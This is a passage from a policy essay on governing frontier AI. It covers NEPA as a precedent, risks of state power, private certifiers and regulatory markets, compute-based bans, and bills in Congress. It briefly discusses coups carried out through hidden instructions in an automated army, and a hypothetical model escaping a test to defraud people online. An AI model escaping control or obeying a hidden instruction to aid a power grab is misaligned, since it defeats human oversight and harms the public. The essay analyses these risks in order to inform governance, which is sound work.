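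NEPA is essentially an information law. It requires an agency to investigate and publish the environmental harm an action would cause before taking it, but does not forbid the harm. This makes it an uncomfortable precedent for Winter and Bullock's programme, which also begins with information. NEPA became an obstacle because an agency cannot act until its review is complete, and opponents can ask a court to overturn an approval because the review lacked detail.

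The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) was supposed to make agencies better informed, but it ended up consuming their capacity. *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to make building easier, reports that agencies wrote ever longer documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. A former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency guessed that as much as 90 per cent of the detail served only that purpose. In a survey, Forest Service staff said that the likelihood of litigation influenced their decisions more than environmental impacts did. A major programme of controlled burns, which protect forests from larger fires, can take seven years to begin.

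Tabarrok also claims that NEPA now burdens clean energy more than oil and gas, and there is good evidence for part of this. Congress created a categorical exclusion for oil and gas exploration and some production wells in 2005, while a geothermal plant can need up to seven reviews. In the Institute for Progress's count of current reviews at the Bureau of Land Management, 19 of 28 clean-energy projects were undergoing a full environmental impact statement, compared with 5 of 292 fossil-fuel projects. Size explains some of the difference, since a well pad takes up a few acres and a solar farm far more. The essay is wrong that NEPA has no exemptions for solar and wind, because several agencies, including the Department of Energy, have categorical exclusions for them.

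The delays look less dramatic when compared with those of other projects. Impact statements took an average of 26 months for solar and 43 for onshore wind, against 54 for all projects, according to Resources for the Future's *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster*. Opponents sued nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects, but the agencies won most of the cases, and the projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to start operating as the others. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) found that lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and seriously delayed six more. Only 10 per cent of the solar capacity and 3.7 per cent of the wind capacity added between 2010 and 2023 went through NEPA review.

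The Institute for Progress draws the opposite conclusion from that last figure. It argues that developers avoid federal land because they fear the review, which would explain why Nevada, Arizona and New Mexico have relatively little solar power despite some of the country's best sunshine. It also cites Cape Wind, an offshore wind project near Massachusetts that spent eight years getting its permit and then won 31 of 32 lawsuits. By then its investors had given up, and the developer had lost $100 million. Nobody can count the projects that developers never proposed, so the size of this deterrent effect can only be guessed. The evidence up to 2023 indicates that NEPA did place a real burden on clean energy, but a smaller and less lopsided one than the essay suggests.

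Later events weaken the essay's argument by showing that the mistake could be corrected, but they also support it, because Congress was still correcting the mistake more than fifty years after passing the law. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that judges owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases and that an agency need not study separate projects upstream or downstream (Environmental Law Reporter, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). In November 2026 the Senate voted 62–33 for a bill that would shorten the deadlines again and limit lawsuits (Portuondo and Cruz, *Senate passes landmark permitting deal*, 2026). The bill then went to the House.

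But the Trump administration has also used the review process selectively. In 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that cut a full review to about 28 days for many energy projects, but excluded solar and wind. That July, according to USA Today's *Is America Done with Clean Energy?* (2025), it ordered new reviews that could lead to the cancellation of wind and solar projects it had already approved but that opponents were challenging in court. This is better evidence for the redirection argument than anything in the earlier record, because a procedure that environmentalists won to protect nature became a means of blocking wind farms. The Supreme Court's remedy of more deference to agencies doesn't help here, because it also applies to agencies that want to obstruct projects.

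The commenter tlevin said that the argument from NEPA needs some reason to expect AI rules to resemble NEPA rather than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on CFCs and leaded petrol. Supporters of international limits would add treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which restrain governments themselves. For domestic rules, I think the resemblance depends on whether they share the two features that made NEPA harmful, which are a required step before anyone can act and a vague standard that outsiders can sue to enforce. A licence to release a model would have both if it set a vague standard of safety and let rivals or campaigners sue. The mandatory pre-release testing that Egan and colleagues want the government to prepare would have at least the first, while a rule that only required an occasional email to the Commerce Department would have neither.

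### Telling officials that AI is powerful

Advocacy can also do harm without producing any law. Some people who want to pause AI development worry that their own warnings could make politicians want the technology. To persuade a minister that AI could end humanity, an advocate has to explain that it could outwit armies and outperform every laboratory. The minister may decide that nobody should build it, or that their own country should build it first.

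Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom warned of the dangers of powerful AI long before anyone could build it. Many readers took the warnings as a reason not to try, but a few arguably took them as a reason to build it first, and their companies are now racing each other. The warnings also led to the field of AI safety research, so it is hard to say whether they did more harm than good. Governments that tried to build it first could do much more damage than a start-up, since they have armies and can compel people to work for them.

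A single government can start an AI race. Suppose advocates convince five governments that AI is extremely powerful, and each has an 80 per cent chance of responding with restraint. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, which leaves a 67 per cent chance that at least one races. These numbers are invented, and real governments watch each other, so either restraint or racing could spread. Still, persuading most governments to be careful may achieve little if another races.

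The usual reply is that the race has already begun among companies backed by the money of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Governments can see that, so they learn little from one more warning. This is truer now than it was in 2024, but a government that already has an AI programme can still become more interested and multiply its budget by ten. Some advocates even hope that state projects would slow progress by dividing scarce engineers and chips among more competitors. That seems optimistic, because governments would also pay for more chips. A better reply, on which much of the case for a pause depends, is that only governments can make a treaty to limit AI, and they won't do so for a technology they consider unimportant.

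The mechanism applies more to public campaigns than to hiring. A tester who measures what a model can do may calm a minister who has heard exaggerated claims. But the security services can learn from the same measurements which model would be most useful to them, and that may tempt a government more than vague alarm would.

### The narrow corridor

The danger from the state depends on what AI would allow officials to do, as well as on what they want today. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. (Justin Bullock, of Texas A&M University, is not the Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.) The paper uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives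 only where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society. On the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

A country can leave the corridor, because both sides keep trying to gain power, and technology can shift the balance between them. Factory work, for example, helped democracy by bringing large numbers of people together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Bullock and colleagues describe how AGI might have the opposite effect.

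Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and AI makes observation much easier. Police officers now look at a camera's recording after someone reports a crime, but software could watch every camera continuously. The state could then enforce every law perfectly, including the many that legislators wrote assuming enforcement would be imperfect. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it, and police officers mostly let them. As software takes over decisions from clerks and inspectors, control also passes to the few people who direct the software.

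Soldiers and police officers also restrain governments, and AI could remove that restraint. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover, points out that a government can't treat its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. The paper argues that automation would weaken both restraints, and that a state with advanced AI might predict a protest and shut it down before it had any effect.

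These arguments are mostly about governments using AI, whereas the capacity in question is the ability to understand it. A police force can buy surveillance software without employing anyone who could evaluate a frontier model. The two capacities overlap, since engineers who understand AI are also best able to help a ministry deploy it. But a funder who fears the despotic Leviathan has more reason to object to an automated police force than to a testing laboratory.

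More capable software could even make the state less oppressive. The US tax authority audits many families who claim a tax credit for low earners, and Black single mothers suffer disproportionately. Bullock and colleagues trace this partly to a crude automated system that picks these returns because they are simple enough that it can process them. A better system could consider people's circumstances and handle the complicated returns of the rich.

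The corridor argument also counts against a weak state. If AGI spreads faster among private groups than among public agencies, criminals or insurgents could overwhelm the authorities, and citizens might stop regarding the state as legitimate. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model. Once competing and freely downloadable models can hack as well as Mythos, a much smaller group could paralyse important digital infrastructure at a critical moment. A government without technical staff would have trouble recognising such an attack. Because a weak state is also dangerous, Bullock and colleagues want governments to stay involved with AI. They recommend technologies that protect privacy, human oversight of automated decisions, and more planning for AGI before it arrives.

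### Seizing power with AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a small group could stage a coup with an automated army, taking control of it through hidden instructions in the software, a cyberattack or political manoeuvring. The group might be a foreign enemy, employees of the company that built the system, or the country's own leaders, in what is called a "self-coup". A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plot. AI systems that obey whoever controls them remove that obstacle.

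*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that AI raises the state's capacity but also makes its leaders dependent on the companies and software agents that provide it. Rulers have traditionally protected themselves from coups by dividing armed force among rival bodies. The paper argues that with AI, this helps only if no single coalition can block every route by which lawful authorities could regain control. Suppose there are three such routes. One needs cloud provider A and the army, the second needs provider B and the police, and the third needs provider A and the police. Provider A and the police could together block all three, even though power looks well divided.

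The conspirators may also have no connection with the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model that nobody outside the company has seen. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gain power for themselves, and a government that knew nothing about the model could not stop them. In this case, the government's ignorance raises the danger, and inspectors or reporting duties would reduce it.

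Warnings about coups, like other warnings, can increase the danger they describe. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-Enabled Coups* suggested that leaders who believed in the risk might install allies to supervise the AI companies, so that any seizure of power favoured their own side, and might also speed up the race with China. The commenter offered this more as a possibility to consider than as a prediction.

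People who fear both AI and the state have to compare the two dangers. In the debate on Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the answer depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. Very strong controls look necessary to someone who puts the chance above 80 per cent, but someone who puts it at 10 per cent may find the controls comparably risky, because they could lead to totalitarianism or leave AI safety to governments that are worse at it than companies. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, replied that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent that.

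Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that regulation often goes wrong but that the world would be worse off without it. He did not want more regulation in general, but proposed that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. Public disclosure matters to anyone worried about concentrated power, because a confidential report would inform the president but not the opposition, the courts or the press. The drawback of publishing is that rival states also learn what companies have built.

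Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal was to move all AGI research into a single United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries would watch the work and vote on each major training run. That would make it much harder for one president or chief executive to take control in secret. But anyone who gained control of the project, by winning the votes or ignoring them, would face no rival system.

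## The case for waiting and relying on private oversight

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, shares Tabarrok's distrust of officials but still wants somebody to oversee AI companies. In 2025 he spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would help the company's leaders shape policy on frontier AI (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). He kept the right to write independently. He had formed most of the views below before he took the job, but OpenAI would gain from some of them.

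### Why Ball wants government to react

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, defining it as AI that is reliably better than people at every kind of mental work. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks such a system is unlikely to turn on humanity, but he takes misuse seriously. He doesn't think it is enough that the law already punishes misuse, because suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic would not help much. He also worries that ordinary people will lose their bargaining power once AI does most mental work. He thinks technological revolutions don't always go well, and believes that farming left most people worse off than hunting and gathering for a very long time, though historians dispute this.

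The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how someone with these fears could oppose most attempts to govern AI. Ball answered partly that in a democracy, voters are supposed to want something and the government is supposed to respond, and that his time in the White House convinced him the American government can rarely do anything else. He makes exceptions for well-defined problems. Quantum computers will almost certainly be able to break today's encryption, so the US government was right to set standards for stronger encryption in advance. He would also build defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks now, because he sees them as similar enough.

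Rules for AI systems themselves are harder to write in advance because nobody knows how the systems will work. Ball's example is a model that learns new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this with an enormous working memory, which would change little for governance. Or they might let the model keep updating its own weights, so that it would no longer be the same model that passed its safety test. A law written for one of these designs could work badly for the other.

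Early rules might even strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Ball fears that a few AI companies could become rich enough to dominate everyone else, much as a few dozen families dominate the South Korean economy. Open models, which anyone can download, might spread that power more widely, so a safety law that made them too risky to publish could entrench those companies. Ball admits that open models might be a terrible idea, and treats this uncertainty as a reason not to decide yet. In 2026 he still liked them in spirit but called their economics and the national-security problems "pretty rough".

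He also expects AI to change government, so he sees little point in extending ageing agencies to cover a technology that may soon make better institutions possible. He would bet his own money on his forecasts, but he does not think 60 or 70 per cent confidence justifies imposing a policy on millions of people, because the wider consequences of a technology are much harder to predict than its progress.

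Ball's record fits that distinction. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had expected models with alarming hacking abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos proved him right in April 2026. But he also wrongly predicted that the Chinese company DeepSeek would stop publishing its best model by the end of March 2026.

Wiblin objected that a government that waits until a danger is obvious may run out of time, and that early rules would let officials learn from small mistakes. Ball's argument answers this objection better for rules than for hiring staff, because a premature law can commit a whole industry to the wrong design, while an engineer hired too early can move to a different project. Waiting can also lock in outcomes, since investors and customers make commitments in the meantime. The concentration of power that Ball fears could therefore become hard to reverse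 even without regulation.

### Two Californian bills

Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 but supported its successor. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, at first required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not contribute to large-scale harm (The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*). It would also have made large AI companies liable for catastrophes their models caused (Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*), and its original version would have created a body to oversee them. About a day after the text appeared, Ball attacked the bill in an essay called "California's effort to strangle AI". Later amendments softened his opposition, but he still thought the liability was premature and disliked basing the law's coverage of a model on the computing power used to train it.

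His objection to a central regulator is political. Once AI threatens their jobs, teachers, actors and therapists will ask any official with power over AI companies for protection. An office created to prevent engineered pandemics might end up deciding how many human teachers a classroom needs. *Guide to SB 1047* attributes a similar warning to the economist Tyler Cowen, that regulators will go looking for things to regulate. It also imagines a narrow law preventing such overreach. A governor sees a misleading picture online and wants to shut down the chatbot Grok, but the attorney general points out that SB 1047 deals only with catastrophic harm.

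Ball's best evidence is that Nevada and Illinois have passed laws reserving mental health services for human providers. These laws show that the pressure from interest groups is real, but also that such groups can get what they want from a legislature without first capturing a regulator. Ball would at least prefer that they go through a legislature, because he thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly.

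After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball still told the Lawfare podcast that publishing safety plans was a good idea for the industry. A year later he supported SB 53, which kept SB 1047's transparency requirements but dropped its liability for catastrophes. He had changed his mind partly because of o1-preview, an OpenAI model released soon after the last amendments to SB 1047. Because it could reason through problems step by step, he concluded that dangerous abilities were closer than he had thought. He had also come to understand SB 1047's supporters better.

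Ball seems to prefer SB 53 to SB 1047 because of who decides what counts as safe. Under SB 53 a company writes its own safety framework and outsiders can criticise it, whereas SB 1047 would have let courts decide whether the company had been careful enough. This is not simply a preference for information duties over rules, since SB 53 is a binding law with penalties, and he still dislikes its computing threshold. Ball adds that the delay did little harm, since no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is true, but a year without one is weak evidence about disasters that everyone expects to be rare.

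### Private certifiers

Ball does not think transparency is enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police could not pursue them all, but the developer could prevent many of them at once. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) therefore proposes that government-licensed private organisations certify developers.

A legislature would create a commission. Its members might include the director of NIST, and the president and Congress would appoint others, ideally from outside government. The commission would license certifiers that were technically and legally credible and independent of the industry. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers that chose to join.

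Developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits for damages over their customers' misuse. If a customer used a certified model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also never cover the developer's own accidents, such as Ball's example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers online. The Hugging Face breach was an accident of this kind, so OpenAI could still have been sued over it under this scheme.

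Ball defends the exchange by comparing AI with the telephone. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company for carrying the call. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and since intelligence plays a part in everything people do, almost any misuse of AI might count as foreseeable. Lawsuits also compensate victims inefficiently, because only about half of the money reaches them. But Ball grants that many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Phone customers have a public regulator in place of the right to sue, whereas victims of AI misuse would have a private certifier picked by the developer.

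He suggests a compromise: full protection would apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million of damage. The limit seems essential, because without it the scheme would remove the threat of lawsuits for the disasters that most require care.

Because developers choose their certifier, certifiers might compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. Under Ball's safeguard, if a lax certifier approves a developer whose model then causes a major harm, the commission can withdraw the certifier's licence. All of the certifier's clients then lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This should give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers from the start.

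Whether A does so depends on how seriously it takes the threat. Let *s* be what A saves each year by choosing the lax certifier, *p* the yearly chance that the commission withdraws the licence, and *L* what losing the protection would cost A. The strict certifier is the better choice only if *pL* is greater than *s*. As an invented example, if the lax certifier saves A $50 million a year and *p* is 2 per cent, *L* has to exceed $2.5 billion. If the commission has too few engineers to recognise a negligent audit, *p* might be 0.2 per cent, and *L* would have to exceed $25 billion. The threat is also weaker if A can quickly get a new certificate elsewhere, or if most of the industry uses one certifier, because the commission will hesitate to strip so many companies of protection at once.

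### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of this idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who first published it in 2019. Anthropic and Ball's employer would both be subject to the oversight. The latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), would make it compulsory. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which could fine them, though they could switch to another.

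The government would set targets for the regulators, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would compete to meet them cheaply. One might analyse data from every car, for example, and another might find a better method. In principle, no regulator could win customers by being lenient, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that missed its target.

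Hadfield and Clark want public targets because many questions about AI are not technical. Engineers can write the standard for steamboat boilers because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. But private standards bodies have also begun to write standards for discrimination by hiring programs, and people disagree about what counts as discrimination. Those standards are also hard to obtain. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization and had to agree not to share them. Ball's certifiers would write their own standards too, but his proposal partly avoids the disagreement over what to prevent by concentrating on physical injury and loss of property, where people disagree less about what is bad.

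Targets work best for frequent harms. A government can count car crashes and revoke a regulator's licence when there are too many, but it has to act before a biological attack happens. For this risk, Hadfield and Clark would set a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed company to probe their models for weaknesses. A panel of experts would license testing companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model did not help terrorists make biological weapons. The panel would also define "high confidence" and keep revising the definition. So for the gravest risks, the market would depend on the judgement of a few experts working for the government.

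In April 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute ran a workshop in Toronto where 33 experts discussed whether regulatory markets were workable. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that in 2026 Illinois passed a bill requiring audits of frontier AI companies, and Connecticut and Virginia authorised studies or pilot programmes for private verification bodies. These measures are too recent to show whether private auditors stay strict when their clients can leave.

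### Permissionless innovation

Other advocates of waiting see less need for new institutions of any kind. Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Society can deal with most problems as they appear, through courts, competition and changing habits. A rule that makes inventors prove safety first also prevents benefits that nobody could have foreseen, and nobody complains about losses they don't see. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* similarly puts the burden of proof on the would-be regulator.

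John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy", a line quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*. He thinks rules about what AI may say come close to censorship, and that competition in the media, universities and civil society will correct AI's bad effects as it did with earlier technologies. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or the internet would do, and he sees no reason to think regulators will do better this time. *Cochrane's Law*, by chandsooran, summarizes his essay as saying that governments should wait for experience to show what AI does and what harm it causes.

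Cochrane was arguing against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had written that disrupting complex social relations can have many unforeseen consequences and that governments and others should pay more attention to them. Both arguments start from the premise that we don't know what will happen. Cochrane's essay is subtitled "Just Relax", but even a sympathetic reader at The Volokh Conspiracy, a mostly libertarian law blog, was somewhat more worried than Cochrane.

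Learning from experience works well when the early mistakes are small enough to repair, as with misleading chatbots and changes in the job market, where harm builds up in public view and people can respond. It does not suit an engineered pandemic, because the first one could kill millions. Ball's remark about suing Al-Qaeda also applies to Cochrane's argument.

### The need for a competent supervisor

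The main reply to all these proposals is that private oversight still needs public officials who understand AI. Ball's commission would have to judge whether certifiers were careful and investigate when something went wrong. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would need technical expertise to judge private regulators, and that those regulators must face a realistic threat of losing their licences. Even Thierer's default has an exception for a compelling case of serious harm, and a government without technical staff would struggle to recognise such a case.

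Some of Ball's reasons for rejecting a central regulator also count against his commission. He points out that Congress underfunds even work that both parties support. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for instance, has too little money and outdated computers. Private certifiers could raise money from donors, but the commission would rely on Congress. Ball also warns that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. The commission would have the same problem with the certifiers, which would hire some of their staff from AI companies. Ball proposes limiting the proportion of such staff and making them sell their shares, which would reduce the conflict of interest but leave the commission no better informed.

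He accepts much of the case for government capacity. He acknowledges that the British and American testing institutes recruited able experts despite government pay, and he wants developers to let the government test models for national-security risks before release. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that about 20 people were improvising federal AI policy and that 15 of them had little background in the subject. He was glad to see senior officials rediscovering the Action Plan's ideas about technical competence in government and outside evaluation. His view of staffing is close to Winter and Bullock's, since a government that is supposed to react to problems needs people who can recognize them.

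He supports only some kinds of capacity. He would not give his commission broad power to make rules, and he opposes the administration's move towards classified testing because the public would not learn what the most advanced models can do. Yet he admires the confidentiality of bank supervision, in which an official can privately warn a bank about a problem before it has broken any rule. The two positions can just about be reconciled, since a bank's customers at least know that the bank exists, whereas secret tests could involve models the public has never heard of.

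Hadfield and Clark accept more government authority than Ball, since they would force companies to buy oversight. But they doubt that government engineers would invent good tools for it, because governments are bad at taking the necessary risks. On their view, another government engineer is worth hiring to check private testers' work, but less so to develop new tests, as staff at Britain's AI Security Institute do.

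Stronger free-market advocates do not support more government capacity. Business groups opposed even SB 53's information requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly analysis. A Semafor column asked how far lawmakers could go before the state's largest source of tax revenue began to leave. Cochrane's argument also seems to leave little room for a bigger testing agency. If regulators cannot foresee what a technology will do, hiring more of them will not help, and they may find more reasons to act.

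Ball's explanation for joining OpenAI raises another difficulty for private oversight. He expects companies to make their most important decisions about new models before release, when rules that apply only on release don't cover them. He had also concluded that he could not think clearly about these companies without working inside one. If an analyst with his contacts could not see enough from outside, a certifier that visits once a year will struggle to, and a commission that mostly sees the certifiers' reports will struggle more.

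## The case that knowledge without binding limits is too little

Ball responded to seeing too little from outside by joining a company. Advocates of binding limits doubt that knowing more is enough, because an official who learns that a model is dangerous but has no power to stop it can only tell others. These advocates disagree about how much power governments need.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wants the strictest limits. It spent most of its history researching how to make a superintelligent system safe. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now take priority over that research. Its leaders had concluded that it was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

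Suppose, using invented numbers, that continued development carries a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, that better-informed governments would cut this to 88 per cent, and that an effective halt would cut it to 20 per cent. The halt would do far more, but two percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe would still be worth more than nearly anything else a government buys. So even a group as pessimistic as MIRI has reason to oppose hiring experts only if hiring them makes a halt less likely. MIRI also has to hope that its warnings lead governments to stop rather than race.

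The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, did not call for a pause but wanted the government to be able to impose one. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its model law in a 2025 appeal for donations. The law would require developers of the most advanced systems to hire private auditors. A small new government office would check the audits and block a release if an audit did not satisfy it.

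Its best argument is that voluntary testing produces poor knowledge. Outside evaluators have little bargaining power because a company that dislikes their demands can skip the audit. According to Green-Lowe, most therefore test, often in a rush, a preview version that lacks some of the final model's abilities. If the law required an audit before release, auditors could insist on seeing the final model. The group also accepted that officials will never know everything a company knows about its own risks, so it proposed letting groups of victims sue over disasters that cause at least $1 billion in damage, even if the developer had a permit. This would give companies a reason to act on what only they know.

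### How much time is left

Winter and Bullock want to start early because competent institutions take years to build. That argument fails if superintelligence arrives before they can be built. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently left the American testing center, put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third on the current path, and thought it pretty likely that someone would need to slow the process. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes this estimate and describes advocates who have given up on policy. These advocates expect that, perhaps by the summer of 2027, AI companies will reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors.

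Short timelines count against slow laws too. Most of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest proposal in Congress, would take effect only after 18 months. Christiano's estimate of a one-third chance of superintelligence covers only the first year. If the chance stays at one third a year, the chance that superintelligence arrives within those 18 months is 1 − (2/3)^1.5, or about 46 per cent. If Congress also needs six months to pass the law, the chance that superintelligence arrives before it takes effect is about 56 per cent. A treaty with China would probably take even longer.

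Hashim and colleagues reply that Congress can move fast when it wants to, and that the states might move faster. On 18 November a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that California be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The next day the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on its recommendations with the legislature in January. That is still only a promise. The time argument favours whatever can start soon, including some kinds of capacity. A new tester at Britain's AI Security Institute could start work within months, whereas a new American agency might well be ready too late.

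### Whether gathering information postpones limits

Companies may welcome a duty to report because it burdens them little and lets legislators tell voters that they have acted. Officials might then collect reports for years before anyone proposes a limit.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 raised a version of this worry. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the main bill then before Congress, might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and could forestall stronger regulation later. But this argument concerns weak laws in general, not information gathering in particular. It is also hard to tell what Anthropic wants, because in June it had proposed a testing regime, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse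 the release of a model that failed.

California's experience suggests that a weaker law doesn't necessarily prevent stricter ones, since the report recommending shutdown powers came less than 14 months after SB 53. SB 53 didn't displace a stricter law either, because SB 1047 had already failed. The trade groups probably wouldn't have opposed SB 53 if they had seen it as protection against something worse, though they may have hoped for no law at all.

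Information alone has not produced limits quickly either. Green-Lowe's group held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years and found that many staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. None of the bills it helped edit passed, though that Congress was unusually unproductive. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, attributes the present urgency to recent AI incidents as well as experts' warnings. Postponement of limits therefore seems a real possibility but not the usual result. It is most likely when a law that only gathers information also prevents other legislatures from going further.

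### Whether a ban is simpler

A regulator that licenses models has to judge each one. The FRONTIER Act, another proposal in Congress, would judge developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that standard would take experts in biology, computer security and economics, and they would still disagree. A flat ban on training any model with more than a certain number of computing operations would avoid these judgments, because an inspector would only have to count the operations.

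Counting computing operations is easy when the limit is high. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The widely used Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40 per cent. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. A site that large draws tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a lasting halt would need a falling limit. At 10²⁴ operations, the same run would need only about 290 chips, which would fit in one room. Newer chips would reduce both numbers. Somebody would also have to decide when to lower the limit, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise it.

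The government would also have to know where the chips are. The Center for AI Policy's model law would make wholesalers report when they sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and make the largest data centres check who their customers are. It would let the government pay analysts more, because Green-Lowe assumes that the sales data will be of little use without competent people to read them. Even the seller may not know where its chips end up. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

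Knowing where the chips are does not show how they are being used. Companies use the same hardware to train models and to run them for customers, and a developer could split a forbidden training run among several sites. Inspectors would need to tell these uses apart, preferably without learning trade secrets. Abroad, they would also need permission to enter data centres, or intelligence good enough to make entry unnecessary. Without inspection, a country can secretly break a ban it has signed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons in simple words but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped to sponsor it, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for most of the following two decades.

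Other prohibitions are harder to enforce than a limit on computing. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so officials enforcing a ban on it would have to judge how much of a company's research its own models were doing. A ban on superintelligence needs a definition of the term. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced such a ban in September. According to the magazine Reason, their bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

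A ban removes the need to decide whether a particular model is safe, which is the hardest judgement in the field. For a short emergency stop at a handful of known American companies, that may eliminate most of the work, and a few inspectors and some protected whistleblowers might be enough. But a worldwide halt lasting years would need people to track chips, inspect data centres and analyse intelligence, probably more people than a licensing office would need.

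### The three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for binding federal rules on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

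The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, in which a new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules and license private verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Trahan's November revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would also cover risks from recursive self-improvement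 and let states go further than the federal rules.

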